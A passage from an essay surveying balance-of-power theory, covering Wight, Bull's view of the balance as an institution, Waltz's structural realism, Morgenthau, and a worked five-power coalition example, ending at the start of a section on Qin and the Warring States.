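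Wight inferred from this and two similar cases, Prussia before its defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806 and Romania in the Russo-Turkish War of 1877, that the law holds for states in proportion to their strength, confidence and internal cohesion. Weak and corrupt states, especially under a despot or a narrow clique, tend to drift towards the dominant power. States with popular governments and no great social divisions tend to resist it, whether they are democracies or dictatorships. Three cases are thin support for so broad a rule, but it is interesting because it makes balancing depend on conditions inside each state and not on norms among them. Realists can also draw on it, because if states that ignore the balance come to ruin, the survivors will be those that observed it, whatever their intentions.

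Molloy argues that Wight's whole theory of international society has a realist foundation. He connects this with Wight's Christianity, since a believer in original sin could hardly expect sinful people to build a sound international order. Wight did write in 1948 that the balance was "inherently unstable". Molloy's best evidence is a passage in *Power Politics* where Wight says that law and institutions are "governed and circumscribed by the struggle for power". His use of Wight's nine meanings is less convincing. He quotes five of them, from the aggrandisement of the great powers to predominance, and finds realist logic in each, but he omits the principle that power ought to be evenly distributed, which Wight compared to a constitution.

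Other papers in the 2023 collection count against a purely realist reading. In one, Wight rejected the Kantian implication that peace takes care of itself and concluded that purposeful action is necessary. In a paper for the British Committee in January 1960, he defined peace as "freedom at the price of vigilance". The collection also reprints his last essay on the balance, from 1973, in which he described the League of Nations as an attempt to make the balance "more rational, more reliable, and therefore more effectively preventive". He thus treated the balance as something that people could try to improve, rather than a mechanism that ran by itself.

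Some of the inconsistency may come from the state of the texts. *The Political Skeleton of International Relations* (2013), a blog post on *Power Politics*, notes that Wight wrote the book's chapters over twenty years and left some in draft. Wight probably intended some of the inconsistency as well. Hall (2006), in *The International Thought of Martin Wight*, thinks Wight sometimes chose to be enigmatic and rarely set out his own position in his published work on international relations. Bull, who knew him well, in the end placed him outside all three traditions.

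Wight agreed with Butterfield that governments must act to keep a balance and that they can fail to do so. He differed in thinking that most of them, most of the time, had acted for their own preservation. Such action makes the balance contrived in Bull's sense, but it does not make it a common good. Wight saw more cooperation in the eighteenth-century principle of the balance and in the Concert of Europe, the loose association of the great powers after 1815, which he considered in essence a common agreement based on the balance. His general defence of the balance was more modest and rested on comparing it with the alternatives, universal anarchy and universal dominion. He thought it preferable to anarchy and had not been persuaded that dominion was worth submitting to.

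## Bull's view of the balance as an institution

Wight collected nine meanings of the phrase "balance of power". In *The Balance of Power and International Order*, the fifth chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) kept to Vattel's meaning and asked how such a balance contributes to order among states, and whether it still did so in the 1970s. He owed a lot to Wight, and Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, even calls Bull's chapters on institutions "highly derivative" of *Power Politics*. But most of the early Committee members were historians, while Bull had studied philosophy in Sydney and approached the subject mainly by defining terms and reasoning from them.

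### Four distinctions

Bull called a balance between two powers simple and a balance among three or more complex. Only a simple balance needs rough parity, so, as Little points out, a complex one looks easier to preserve. Bull did not pursue this point, although Waltz soon argued that a simple balance is easier to preserve.

A general balance exists when no power dominates the states system as a whole, and a local balance when none dominates a particular region. One can exist without the other. During the Cold War neither superpower could dictate to the other, but the United States was preponderant in the Caribbean and the Soviet Union in eastern Europe. The rules that restrain great powers in the general balance are much weaker at the local level, so they give less protection to a small state next to a great power.

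Bull also distinguished what governments believe about the distribution of power from the distribution itself. In the winter of 1939–40 many Europeans thought Germany and the western Allies were evenly matched, and the German campaign that spring proved them wrong. Governments have to recognise a balance before they can maintain it as an institution, but Bull considered a balance that rests on a mistake "fragile and impermanent". He therefore assumed that governments can be right or wrong about relative power. Morgenthau thought that nobody could ultimately measure power. Little explains that, on Morgenthau's view, governments have to agree on what counts as a balance. If Morgenthau was right, a stable balance depends on a shared understanding even between enemies.

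Part of the difficulty is that there are several kinds of power. Bull compared international politics to a game on "many chessboards". In Little's example, the United States and the Soviet Union were the main players on the nuclear board, but Japan replaced the Soviet Union on the trade and investment board. A player can use a strong position on one board to help it on another, as when a rich state pays for allies. Bull therefore thought that scholars still needed an idea of "overall power", and that the general balance was a balance of overall power.

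His distinction between fortuitous balances, which nobody intends, and contrived ones bears most directly on whether a balance needs shared norms.

### A deadlock between conquerors

Bull thought a fortuitous balance was most likely between two powers that both wanted to dominate. Such powers are in balance only because neither has managed to win. He described this as "a moment of deadlock in a struggle to death between two contending powers".

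A simple example shows why Bull expected a fortuitous balance to be brief. Two powers might each keep 100 regiments, the most they can afford. If one power's revenue grows by three per cent a year and the other's by two, after twenty-five years the first can afford about 209 regiments and the second about 164. The weaker ruler cannot restore parity by raising taxes, because he was already spending everything he could on conquest. He could seek an ally to hold his rival back, but he would then be trying to prevent preponderance, and the balance would no longer be fortuitous.

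Still, Bull's argument does not show that every deadlock must be short. If sieges are as difficult as Hume believed they were in ancient Greece, a lead of 45 regiments may not be enough for conquest, and two powers could remain deadlocked for generations although neither wanted it.

Bull also denied that states have any "inevitable tendency" to form a balance. He argued that the theory of such a tendency assumes every state tries to maximise its relative power. But rulers also have to satisfy people at home, who may prefer lower taxes or new roads to more regiments. If enough governments neglect their relative position, a coalition may not form in time to stop a would-be conqueror.

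This is a good argument against inevitability, but a weaker one against the claim that balances usually form. Domestic demands may distract the state that wants to conquer as well as the states that ought to resist it. Bull's premise therefore makes both conquest and resistance less certain, and we cannot infer from it which will prevail.

If unintended balances are accidental and brief, Europe's long-lasting balance needs explaining. Bull attributed it to the institution that the European powers had developed. But he did little to rule out other explanations, such as difficult terrain or the number of great powers, and his inference depends on doing so.

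### What the balance is for

An institution in Bull's sense has a common goal, and he thought the main goal of the balance was to preserve the system of states, not to keep the peace. In his view, the general balance had prevented the system from turning into a world empire, and local balances had protected weaker states from being absorbed by a strong neighbour. Both had also provided the conditions in which Bull's other four institutions could work: international law, diplomacy, war and the management of international affairs by the great powers.

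Governments that want to preserve the system may have to go to war to stop a power from dominating it, and they may also sacrifice some of its members. Little notes that the number of European states fell most at the settlements of Westphalia in 1648 and Vienna in 1815. Bull repeatedly observed that the great powers cared more about the stability of international society than about the survival of every state in it. The partition of Poland fits this priority. A small state may therefore have less reason than a great power to see the balance as a common good, even though it would probably fare worse under a hegemon, as Vattel's Swiss contemporaries understood.

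### Law and the need to break it

Bull treated the balance of power as the foundation of the other four institutions. Little argues that Bull's analysis supports the view that all five depend on one another.

The balance of power supports international law mainly through reciprocity. A government respects another's frontiers and protects its ambassadors largely because it wants the same treatment. A preponderant state needs this bargain less, since no other state can retaliate effectively when it breaks the rules. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim, whom Bull cites, argued in *International Law* (1905) that a law of nations could exist only if its members were in balance. The law in turn supports the balance by identifying sovereign states as the members of the society and setting out what they owe each other, which gives their common interest in survival some definite content.

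Bull thought that most states obeyed most rules most of the time, but mainly because they judged it to be in their interests. He denied that law was a "motive force in world politics", and he did not base his view of the balance on respect for the law as such.

The law and the balance can also conflict. If a state is arming so fast that its neighbours will soon be unable to resist it, the law still forbids them to attack it, because it has attacked nobody. But if they wait, it may become strong enough to ignore the law. Bull wrote that preserving the balance "often requires the breaking of these rules", and he thought the balance should come first in such cases. Little notes that he gave no example. One possible example is the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807. Denmark was neutral, but the British government feared that Napoleon would seize its fleet, so British forces bombarded the city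 and took the ships.

Putting the balance before the law makes sense if the law would collapse without it, but each government then has to judge for itself when the danger is great enough. A government that wants its neighbour's fleet for other reasons can claim the same exception. Little is less troubled by this, arguing that law and balance are usually compatible and that a state seeking hegemony cannot expect protection from the rules it is challenging. This is a fair answer to Napoleon, but it would not have satisfied the Danes, who were not seeking hegemony.

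### Embassies, wars and peace conferences

To calculate the balance, governments needed to know about each other's armies and intentions, and in Europe permanent embassies supplied much of this information. Bull drew on the French diplomat François de Callières, who argued in 1716 that European states were so closely connected that even the smallest could affect the most powerful. No state was therefore too small for the strongest to consider as an ally. Governments shared information only up to a point, because they wanted potential enemies to see enough of their strength to be deterred but not enough to prepare against it. An embassy is as useful to a ruler who only wants to restrain his rivals as to one who also restrains himself, so the spread of diplomacy is poor evidence of a jointly maintained balance.

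War can be called an institution because states have long had rules about who may fight, for what reasons and by what means. International society outlawed the private wars common in the Middle Ages but kept war between states as a way to enforce the law or to stop one power from dominating the rest. For Bull, war and the threat of war also determined how many states there were and where their frontiers ran, and he called war the "basic determinant" of the system's shape at any one time. He added that since 1945 an overriding need to keep war within tolerable bounds had limited its use for these purposes.

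Little thinks peace negotiations, rather than wars, have determined the shape of the system. After a general war each great power wants a different outcome, but they have to find one that all of them can accept and the smaller states will tolerate. From Utrecht onwards they discussed these settlements in terms of a balance or a just equilibrium. This is better evidence of a shared practice than anything in Bull's account of war, but it is not conclusive, since governments exhausted by fighting may compromise only because they cannot get more.

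### The duties of great powers

Bull held that the great powers were mainly responsible for maintaining the balance. He described them as a kind of club with rules of membership, so there had to be more than one. Rome and imperial China were therefore not great powers in his sense, and the United States would stop being one if it ever dominated all the others.

In Bull's view, great powers have six duties. In their relations with each other, they should preserve the general balance, avoid or control crises, and limit any wars they cannot prevent. They should also keep order in their own regions through their preponderance there, establish spheres of influence, and cooperate on common policies for international society. In return they have special rights, including a right to go to war in some circumstances. Bull thought that other states accepted these rights because the great powers preserved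 the general balance.

These duties are the clearest case of self-restraint in Bull's theory, but his definition of a great power excludes the counterexamples. He wrote that states such as Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, which rejected the duties and tried to overthrow international society, "are not properly speaking great powers". Excluding them makes it true by definition that no great power tries to master Europe, so the claim is not evidence of how reliably the strongest states restrain themselves.

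Scholars also disagree about when the duties began. Gerry Simpson argues that the idea of great powers with special rights and duties emerged only after 1815, whereas Bull traced spheres of influence back to the fifteenth century. Little replies that Simpson means formal duties, written into treaties, while Bull also meant informal ones. Both may be right, but informal duties are harder to document, and Bull cited few sources. Hall complains that the book has fewer than 200 notes in over 300 pages.

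### How nuclear deterrence differs

Under mutual nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in reply. Bull treated deterrence as partly an expression of the balance of power and partly a separate institution, because he saw four differences between the two.

Deterrence concerns only one kind of power, while the general balance concerns overall power. A simple balance needs rough parity, but to deter an attack, a nuclear power needs only enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage after it. If this takes 100 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy nine-tenths of the defender's arsenal, a state with 1,000 warheads can deter a state with 10,000.

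The balance also depends mainly on what the powers can do, whereas deterrence depends on what each believes about the other's will to retaliate. A leader who has decided never to use nuclear weapons can still deter an attack if nobody suspects it. The purposes differ too, since governments maintain deterrence to keep the peace but may go to war to maintain the balance.

Bull thought deterrence had made nuclear war less likely and nuclear powers reluctant to fight each other even with conventional weapons. But he considered it a poor basis for order. It depended on leaders behaving rationally, it did not prevent war by accident or miscalculation, and it offered no way to limit a nuclear war once one had started. He also thought it obstructed the long-term possibility of an order with a more positive basis.

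Little thinks deterrence was cooperative for a brief period, because the superpowers could make it more stable by following common rules. Deterrence itself seems to require very little agreement, since two governments can deter each other while each hopes that the other will collapse. Little cites Emanuel Adler's account of how the United States persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the value of deterrence over defence. In a 1972 treaty, both governments agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, and so to remain vulnerable to each other. This was a form of self-restraint between governments that shared neither an ideology nor much trust.

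### A contrived balance may not be a shared one

In Bull's simplest example of a contrived balance, only one of two powers has a policy of preventing the other from becoming militarily preponderant. The other may want to conquer the world. This is a separately sought balance, like the one the king of Brome kept against Arden. It is contrived, but it is not yet an institution by Bull's definition, because the two powers have no common goal.

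Contrivance cannot distinguish Bull's theory of the balance from the realist one. His larger examples include grand alliances against potentially dominant powers, but each ally may join such an alliance only for its own safety. Bull also discussed theorists of power politics who believe that any threat to the balance will provoke some countervailing tendency. According to Little, he accepted that the balance they describe is also contrived.

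Elsewhere in the chapter, Bull set a stricter standard, under which states maintain the balance jointly. He wrote that each state should oppose the preponderance of others and also "recognize the responsibility not to upset the balance itself", and that all states should share the goal of preserving the balance. However, Little finds scarcely any discussion of self-restraint in Bull's formal account, although self-restraint is what most distinguishes Bull from the realists. In these passages Bull was also explaining what the idea of the balance requires of governments. He would have needed historical evidence to show that they had met those requirements.

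Andrew Hurrell, who wrote the foreword to the 2002 edition, describes Bull's balance of power as "a conscious and continuing shared practice" whose meaning the actors constantly debate. He contrasts this with a mechanical arrangement that acts on states from outside. Little's objection is that Bull made room for the mechanical kind as well. Hurrell captures what Bull most wanted to defend, but he makes the theory look more consistent than it is.

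Bull also thought that governments needed less in common than Wight believed. He recognised that the European great powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had shared a culture and thought the powers of the 1970s had no equivalent bond, though they still had a balance. In his view, fear of unrestricted violence, or a calculation that others would accept limits in return, could create a sense of common interests even without shared values.

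Hall believes that Bull took this position to reassure policymakers that a society of states could survive without a common heritage. Decolonisation was almost complete, the United States had lost in Vietnam, and older members of the English School were pessimistic about a world that the West no longer dominated. Hall is not persuaded by the theory. He describes it as Hobbes without the Leviathan, the sovereign who enforces the rules, and complains that Bull explained in barely three pages how states make and uphold rules. This omission matters a great deal for the balance, since it is unclear what a state that restrains itself can do about one that doesn't.

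### The attack on system and society

Whether a balance is contrived does not show whether it is shared, but Bull's distinction between system and society might. States in a mere system could only restrain each other, while members of a society could also restrain themselves. Little reviews the arguments of three later writers who wanted to abandon the distinction.

Alan James (1993) argued that nobody can conceive of an international system without the features that Bull reserved for a society. Members of a society must also take each other's behaviour into account, which was Bull's test for a system. James therefore proposed keeping the idea of a society and discarding that of a system. If he is right, no balance has ever existed without shared rules, and the English School's position holds without any study of cases. But this would add little to its account, because rules that exist wherever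 states meet cannot explain why some balances last and others collapse.

Robert Jackson (2000) thought that Bull's distinction between system and society reflected a real difference but described it badly. Jackson instead distinguished instrumental behaviour, as when a government considers what others will do because its own plans would otherwise fail, from non-instrumental behaviour, as when a government respects others' legitimate interests because it feels a legal or moral obligation. He placed both kinds within international society. He disliked the word "system" because it encourages the idea that social structures can force people to act.

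His version turns the dispute into a question about motives. That question is clearer than whether two kingdoms form a system or a society, but it is no easier to answer from the historical record, because both motives may lead to the same policy, as with Brome's restraint towards Arden.

Buzan (2004) disagreed with Jackson about what Bull had meant. He thought Bull's system really was mechanical, with states' behaviour following from their material capabilities, much as in Waltz's theory. But he also saw no need for a separate category, and he placed Bull's system at the end of a spectrum of societies where power politics prevails. Next come societies of coexistence, the kind Bull mostly described, then cooperative societies, and finally societies whose members share the same values. On this view, a historian would ask how far along the spectrum states have to be before they maintain a balance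 together.

### Two dynamics in one balance

Little wants to keep the distinction between system and society but finds that Bull uses it in three ways. Sometimes Bull treats a system without a society as a thought experiment, like Hobbes's state of nature, that helps explain why states would want rules. In other places he claims that such systems have existed. His examples include the Spanish and the Aztecs, and the British and the Maori, but Little regards these as first encounters and doubts that any was a lasting system. Bull also describes system and society as two sets of practices that exist side by side, with governments struggling for power and cooperating under common rules at the same time.

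Little builds on this last use. If both sets of practices influence governments, a contrived balance can have two dynamics, which he calls adversarial (the restraint of rivals) and associational (mutual self-restraint). Bull had put both under the word "contrived" because he reasoned from definitions, as philosophers do, and Little's terms separate them again.

Bull agreed with Butterfield that the idea of a general balance came from modern Europe, yet he also described the European balance as one example of a phenomenon found in many periods and continents. Little's distinction between adversarial and associational balances removes this apparent contradiction. He suggests that adversarial balances can form in many places, while the associational balance developed in European international society.

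The two dynamics resemble the separately sought and jointly maintained balances, but the match is not exact. Feng Zhang (2010), in *Reconceiving the balance of power*, quotes Little's full definitions. In an adversarial balance, great powers watch the power of the other states and try to manipulate its distribution "in their own favour" in order to survive. In an associational balance, they recognise a "collective responsibility" to maintain order, and therefore to establish and maintain the balance. The adversarial definition fits a state that only wants to avoid domination, but it also fits a state that does not want a balance at all because it thinks it will be safe only when it dominates everybody else.

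An adversarial balance can still involve norms. Little argues that law, diplomacy and the other institutions affect how rivals restrain each other, so an adversarial balance within a society is very different from Bull's fortuitous deadlock. Two hostile governments that exchange ambassadors can learn about each other's armies and arrange alliances openly, whereas conquerors with no such contact have to guess. Little's argument makes Bull's theory more plausible but also harder to test, because European rivals could have used common institutions without restraining themselves, or acted selfishly while still needing those institutions to balance each other.

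The associational rules also changed over time. While rulers regarded territory as family property, they could transfer a province from one to another to even out their gains. They still did this at the Congress of Vienna, but it became harder as nationalism spread in the nineteenth century, at least within Europe.

Zhang welcomes the associational balance as an important corrective to the usual realist view, but objects that Little does not test the value of his distinction directly against the historical record. The objection is strong. Little sees an associational dynamic in the great settlements after general wars, but we cannot tell from the terms of a settlement whether a government accepted them out of responsibility to the other powers or from exhaustion.

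## The realist view that balances form without being intended

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), published two years after Bull's book, Kenneth Waltz argued that balances of power form repeatedly whether or not anyone aims at them, and he thought he could explain them without settling what governments wanted. He knew that writers had never agreed on what "balance of power" meant. Little (2007) reports in *The Balance of Power in International Relations* that Waltz wondered whether it was "quixotic" to look for a clear theory in such confusion.

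### Two conditions

Waltz argued that a balance of power forms if only two conditions are met: states live under anarchy, and they wish to survive. The states need no common culture or rules, or even an idea of the balance.

Under anarchy, a state has nobody to call on if a neighbour attacks, so it has to provide for its own safety. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a state "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". It therefore prepares for what a strong neighbour could do, even if it believes that neighbour means well today, by building up its own army and economy or by finding allies. If it can choose between two sides, Waltz expected it to prefer the weaker, because the stronger side could dominate it. Other states in the same position do the same, and their separate efforts add up to a counterweight.

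Waltz contrasted balancing among states with a contest to lead a political party. Once one candidate looks certain to win, the others' supporters hurry to join him, which political scientists call bandwagoning. This is safe because the losers keep their liberty and can stand again, whereas a state that helps another to dominate may permanently lose its independence.

Much of Bull's objection to an inevitable tendency towards balance does not apply to Waltz, who assumed that states want at least to survive, not that they always maximise their relative power. Some may want to rule the world, but they will frighten the rest into resisting. Bull's point about domestic politics still applies, and Waltz gave a good example. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, said that if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935, his party would have lost the next election.

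### Firms and states

Waltz borrowed his method from economics. Suppose a loaf costs $1 to make and two bakers each charge $2. One cuts his price to $1.80 to win customers, the other cuts his to $1.60, and the price falls towards $1, though neither baker intended this or likes it. Waltz thought great powers were in much the same position as large firms in a market with few sellers. Little says Waltz considered the two structures identical, or at least alike in form.

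Competition works partly by selection. Firms that spend too much go bankrupt, so the survivors are mostly those that kept their costs down, even if some managers did so from habit or luck. Similarly, states that neglect their power lose territory or independence, so the states that remain are mostly those that kept up with their rivals, whatever their rulers believed.

Competition also leads states to imitate one another. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other powers copied its general staff. Waltz's more surprising example is the Bolsheviks, who came to power preaching world revolution and scorning diplomatic convention. But in 1922 Lenin told the Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to avoid big words at an international conference in Genoa, and Chicherin made a treaty with capitalist Germany.

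Among states, selection probably explains less than imitation does. Waltz could think of only four states that had died against their will in the previous half-century: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Tibet. None was a great power. If great powers seldom die, imitation has to explain most of their balancing, and the English School can use imitation too. Competition may explain why Chicherin learned to behave like a traditional diplomat, but he could copy diplomacy only because other governments had developed it as an institution.

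The comparison with firms also allows for more cooperation than is usually associated with Waltz. A few large firms can learn to keep prices high if each sees the others holding back from competition. Little argues that the logic of Waltz's theory likewise allows an associational balance to emerge, and is intrigued that other readers have almost completely ignored this.

### Balances rather than policies

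Waltz predicted that states would restore a balance after it broke down, not that any particular balance would last. Nor did he think that a balance guaranteed peace. He could have agreed with Francis Sayre, an American official quoted by Little, who said in 1943 that "no peace dependent upon a balance of power lasts". Sayre concluded that governments should abandon the balance, whereas Waltz thought they would go on producing balances as long as there was anarchy.

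Waltz did not claim to explain any one state's foreign policy, because rulers differ in skill and in what their people will put up with. He wrote that expecting the theory to do so would be like expecting the law of gravitation to explain the path of a falling leaf. Unlike the eighteenth-century theorists in Butterfield's account, who also compared the balance to gravitation, Waltz could allow for much blindness in governments, as long as they suffered for it in competition with other states.

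Waltz's theory does not specify when a balance will form. This makes it hard to refute, because a defender can still say that a counterweight is coming even if none has appeared for a generation. When the end of the Cold War left the United States without an equal, Waltz called this "unnatural" and expected other countries, including friends, to "work to right the balance". Little objects that nothing in the 1979 book makes the dominance of one power unnatural, and that the book's argument shows why balancing would not end it.

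Other realists have amended the theory. As Little recounts, Stephen Walt argued that states combine against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest, because threat also depends on geography, offensive weapons and intentions. Randall Schweller argued that Waltz had overlooked states that want to overturn the existing order, and that bandwagoning should be more common than balancing once they are taken into account. John Vasquez concluded that realists had patched the theory so often that their research programme was degenerating.

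Walt's amendment seems more useful than that verdict suggests, because it explains why governments sometimes tolerate a very strong neighbour. But if intentions affect whether states balance, norms may too, since a strong state that follows the rules will look less threatening than one that breaks them.

### Automatic, semi-automatic and manual balances

The American scholar Inis Claude offered a way to place Waltz among earlier writers. His *Power and International Relations* (1962) treated the balance of power, collective security and world government as rival approaches to managing power. In *The balance of power revisited* (1989), he recalled that an irreverent attitude to the balance had been "particularly problematic" for a young American scholar at the time.

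Claude distinguished three accounts of how a balance works. In an automatic balance, rivalry between states produces equilibrium without any of them needing to aim at it. In a semi-automatic balance, most states look after themselves while one, the balancer, deliberately moves to the weaker side, as Britain claimed to do. A manual balance depends on the skill of statesmen in several countries, who have to watch the distribution of power and keep adjusting their policies to it.

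Waltz's balance is automatic. The automatic type covers balances that no one intended and many that states sought separately, since a king can arm deliberately without aiming at equilibrium. Butterfield's and Bull's accounts are closer to the manual type, but that type, like Bull's word "contrived", leaves open whether those who manage the balance restrain themselves.

### Morgenthau's moral consensus

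Morgenthau, though a realist, did not think the European balance had worked automatically. He was a European émigré who published *Politics Among Nations* in 1948, when American leaders had long been suspicious of the balance of power. President Wilson had called it "the great game, now for ever discredited". Little cites Stefano Guzzini's suggestion that Morgenthau set out to teach these leaders the maxims of nineteenth-century diplomacy.

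Morgenthau began with a view close to Waltz's later one, that a balance necessarily follows when several nations seek power. But he did not think opposing forces could explain how stable and moderate the European balance had been. He argued that the nations had to restrain themselves, by accepting the balance as the common framework for their rivalry, before these forces could restrain them. He traced this acceptance to Europe's moral and intellectual unity, and cited Fénelon, Vattel and the historian Edward Gibbon as evidence of it.

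He thought this consensus had prevailed from 1648 to 1772 and again from 1815 to 1933. Between these periods, from the partition of Poland to the defeat of Napoleon, he believed the balance protected neither stability nor the independence of nations.

This is very nearly the English School's jointly maintained balance, a striking position for a realist. But his dates are a problem, because the years of consensus include the wars of Louis XIV and the First World War. At best, the consensus limited what most rulers wanted from a war without stopping them from fighting. He also needed to show that the consensus came first, since rulers might have come to believe in moderation only after finding that they could not defeat each other.

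Morgenthau thought democracy had helped to end the consensus. In a passage that Waltz quotes, he wrote that the democratic selection of officials had "destroyed international morality as an effective system of restraint". Ministers who once felt bound by the standards of an international aristocracy now answered to voters at home. Butterfield, who believed the same rules of policy applied to democracies and monarchies, was more hopeful that the lesson could be learned again.

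### An illustration with five powers

An example with invented numbers shows what a consensus might add to self-interest. One power has a strength of 40 and four others have 15 each. Any two of the four have only 30 between them, so at least three must combine to check the strong power. A power that joins the coalition loses 4, whether or not the coalition succeeds. If it fails, the strong power dominates and each of the four loses 10, in addition to any loss from joining. If it succeeds, all four are safe from domination, including any that stayed out. Each ruler cares only about his own losses, and all four decide at the same time.

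| Powers that join | Combined strength | Loss to each that joins | Loss to each that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none join | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | none stay out |

If nobody joins, each of the four powers loses 10. A power that joined alone would lose 14, so none has a reason to join. If exactly three join, each of them loses 4. A member that left would save 4 but let the strong power in and lose 10, so all three stay. The fourth power loses nothing and has no reason to join. Both outcomes are stable, although the four lose 40 in total when nobody joins and only 12 when three do. With one, two or four members, at least one power would lose less by joining or leaving.

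Self-interest alone does not determine which of the two stable outcomes occurs, because each ruler's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Joining is worthwhile for him only if he thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that exactly two of the other three will join. If he assumes that they choose independently and are equally likely to join, each must have between about a 54 and 78 per cent chance of joining. Below this range he expects to waste his 4, and above it he leaves the job to the others.

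A shared expectation can determine which states combine against a strong power. If all four states believe that the strong power's three nearest neighbours always combine against it, those three will join and none will gain by leaving, so nobody has to enforce the arrangement.

Having prevented one power from dominating, the three victors may become a danger themselves. Together they have 45, more than either the beaten power or the fourth power has alone. If the beaten power kept its full strength and joined the fourth, the two would have 55 and could resist. But if the beaten power has lost more than 10 in the war and the victors have lost nothing, the two outsiders together have less than 45, and the coalition can dominate unless something restrains it.

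### What realists can reply

Realists can explain both difficulties without appealing to norms. First, rulers rarely have to choose at the same time. Suppose the four commit themselves publicly and irrevocably, one after another. The first can stay out because he knows that the other three must then join or lose 10 each. The second joins because he sees that the third and fourth will then find it worth joining too, and they do. Under these conditions, self-interest produces a coalition of three every time.

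The danger also tends to recur. A conqueror usually attacks his neighbours one after another, so his latest victim is already fighting and only two others need to join. After several such wars, governments have a fair idea of what the others will do. According to Little, the theory may then become self-fulfilling, since a great power that expects a coalition against it has not much reason to try for mastery.

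Rulers can work out from geography which of them must act, without any moral consensus. If three of the four share a land border with the strong power and the fourth lies across the sea, all of them can guess that the three neighbours will have to fight.

Members of the victorious coalition could show restraint out of fear of each other, because each has to live with the other two after the war. A beaten power may be a useful ally against them, so each has a selfish reason to preserve it. Waltz gives a similar example from peacetime when discussing Christopher Layne's work. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Waltz asks how they could have fought "when Germany lurked in the background". That reason for restraint didn't require either country to feel any duty to the other.

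### The English School's answer

A coalition that rulers join one after another depends on commitments that they can see and cannot take back. Most alliances begin with a promise, but a ruler who promises to fight gives up nothing until his troops march, so the other rulers need some reason to believe him. Embassies help them judge whether an ally is preparing for war, and his habit of keeping treaties gives them some reason to trust his word. A realist may answer that an army already in the field is commitment enough, but by then the coalition may be too late, as Butterfield feared.

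Waltz admitted part of this difficulty. He wrote that with more than two great powers, uncertainty about their strength multiplies, and it is hard to judge how strong and cohesive a coalition will be. He used this to argue that a world of two powers is simpler, but the English School can use it to explain why Europe, which usually had five or six great powers, needed shared practices.

Repeated danger does not remove the need for those practices either, since it may create them. If governments come to rely on each other to combine against any would-be master, they have acquired a habit that looks much like an institution but still lacks a sense of obligation. If a ruler relied only on an expected ally's interests and the ally stays at home, the ruler has miscalculated. He can accuse the ally of breaking a duty only if he thought the ally had one. Obligation matters when interests change.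 If the loss from joining in the illustration rises from 4 to 11, a purely self-interested ruler will not join, because he would lose only 10 under domination, but a ruler who thinks he owes it to the others might.

Bandwagoning, as Schweller describes it, can also prevent a balance from forming. If one of the four powers joins the strong one for a share of the spoils, their side has 55, and the other three cannot match it even together. A norm against helping a conqueror would help here, though a sufficiently tempting offer might still override it.

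The victors' fear of one another gives the beaten power only limited protection. The three victors could divide its strength of 40 equally, which would leave each of them with about 28. The beaten power would be gone, but no victor would have gained on its partners or given them a new reason to fear it. A far-sighted ruler might still want to preserve the beaten power as a counterweight, but he could not be sure that his allies would be as patient. Realists can accept this result, since three equal powers are still in balance. Bull could also accept it, up to a point, because he put the survival of the system before that of each member. A theory of why a balance survives may do little to explain why victors would spare a defeated state.

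Constructivists, as Little describes them, object to Waltz's starting point because they hold that shared ideas give international politics much of its shape. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argued that "anarchy is what states make of it". On this view, four powers might not see a state with a strength of 40 as a threat if they trusted it. Waltz's point about today's friend is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that trust is risky, and governments might still act on it.

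The English School can accept part of Waltz's mechanism. Little thinks the adversarial side of Bull's balance clearly anticipates that mechanism. Bull recognised that the Cold War balance lacked the general collaboration he saw among the great powers of the nineteenth century. He wanted the superpowers to collaborate more closely and to bring in the other great powers, so he evidently did not believe that a balance would produce norms by itself.

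## Whether balances form where no norms are shared

If Waltz is right, rulers who have never heard of the balance of power should still produce one. The English School makes a less definite prediction. Butterfield expected no lasting balance where rulers had not learned the idea, and Wight doubted that a states-system would form without some common culture. But Little's adversarial balance can arise among rivals who share very little, so the disagreement with Waltz is about whether a balance among strangers would last, and a brief one would refute neither side.

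European history is poor evidence on whether balances form without shared norms. Theorists derived the idea of an automatic balance from that history, but European governments had a doctrine of the balance for much of the same period, so the record fits both an automatic balance and a consciously maintained one.

### Eight studies outside Europe

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from before modern times or from outside Europe. The earliest begins with Assyria and its neighbours in 900 BC, and the latest follows East Asia up to 1900. The others cover the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and, in two chapters, the rise of Rome. The contributors also presented the project in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth,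 Little and colleagues, 2007).

The editors drew two predictions from the theory of an automatic balance. A system should usually have two or more great powers and no single dominant state. When one state threatens to dominate, the others should ally against it, build up their own strength or copy its methods.

To test the first prediction, they needed a rule for deciding when a balance had failed. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, which makes it a matter of degree. They classed a whole system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, even if independent peoples remained at its edges. Under a stricter rule, even the Roman Empire would count as anarchy, because Parthia and the larger German tribes lay beyond its control.

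The editors counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that might come to dominate the system. If a ruler joined the strongest power against a dangerous neighbour, they classed this as bandwagoning, although Walt might have called it balancing. They defended this narrow definition by arguing that a systemic balance survives only if states put local quarrels aside.

The outcome was hegemony "over and over again". This counts against any theory that expects balances to be normal, but it does not prove that rulers never tried to balance. The editors went on to ask whether rulers had tried and failed.

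The eight chapters provide fewer than eight independent tests, since two deal with Rome and two with the Greeks. The editors also chose systems that most scholars of international relations barely knew, rather than drawing cases at random. Much of the evidence about ancient systems comes from empires that kept records, which may bias the sample towards conquest. But Waltz claimed that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", and a few clear failures are enough to refute such a broad claim.

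### Qin and its six rivals

Waltz mentioned the Warring States of ancient China as an example of competition that resembled Europe's. The political scientist Victoria Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, agrees about the resemblance and points out that one state, Qin, eventually conquered all the others.

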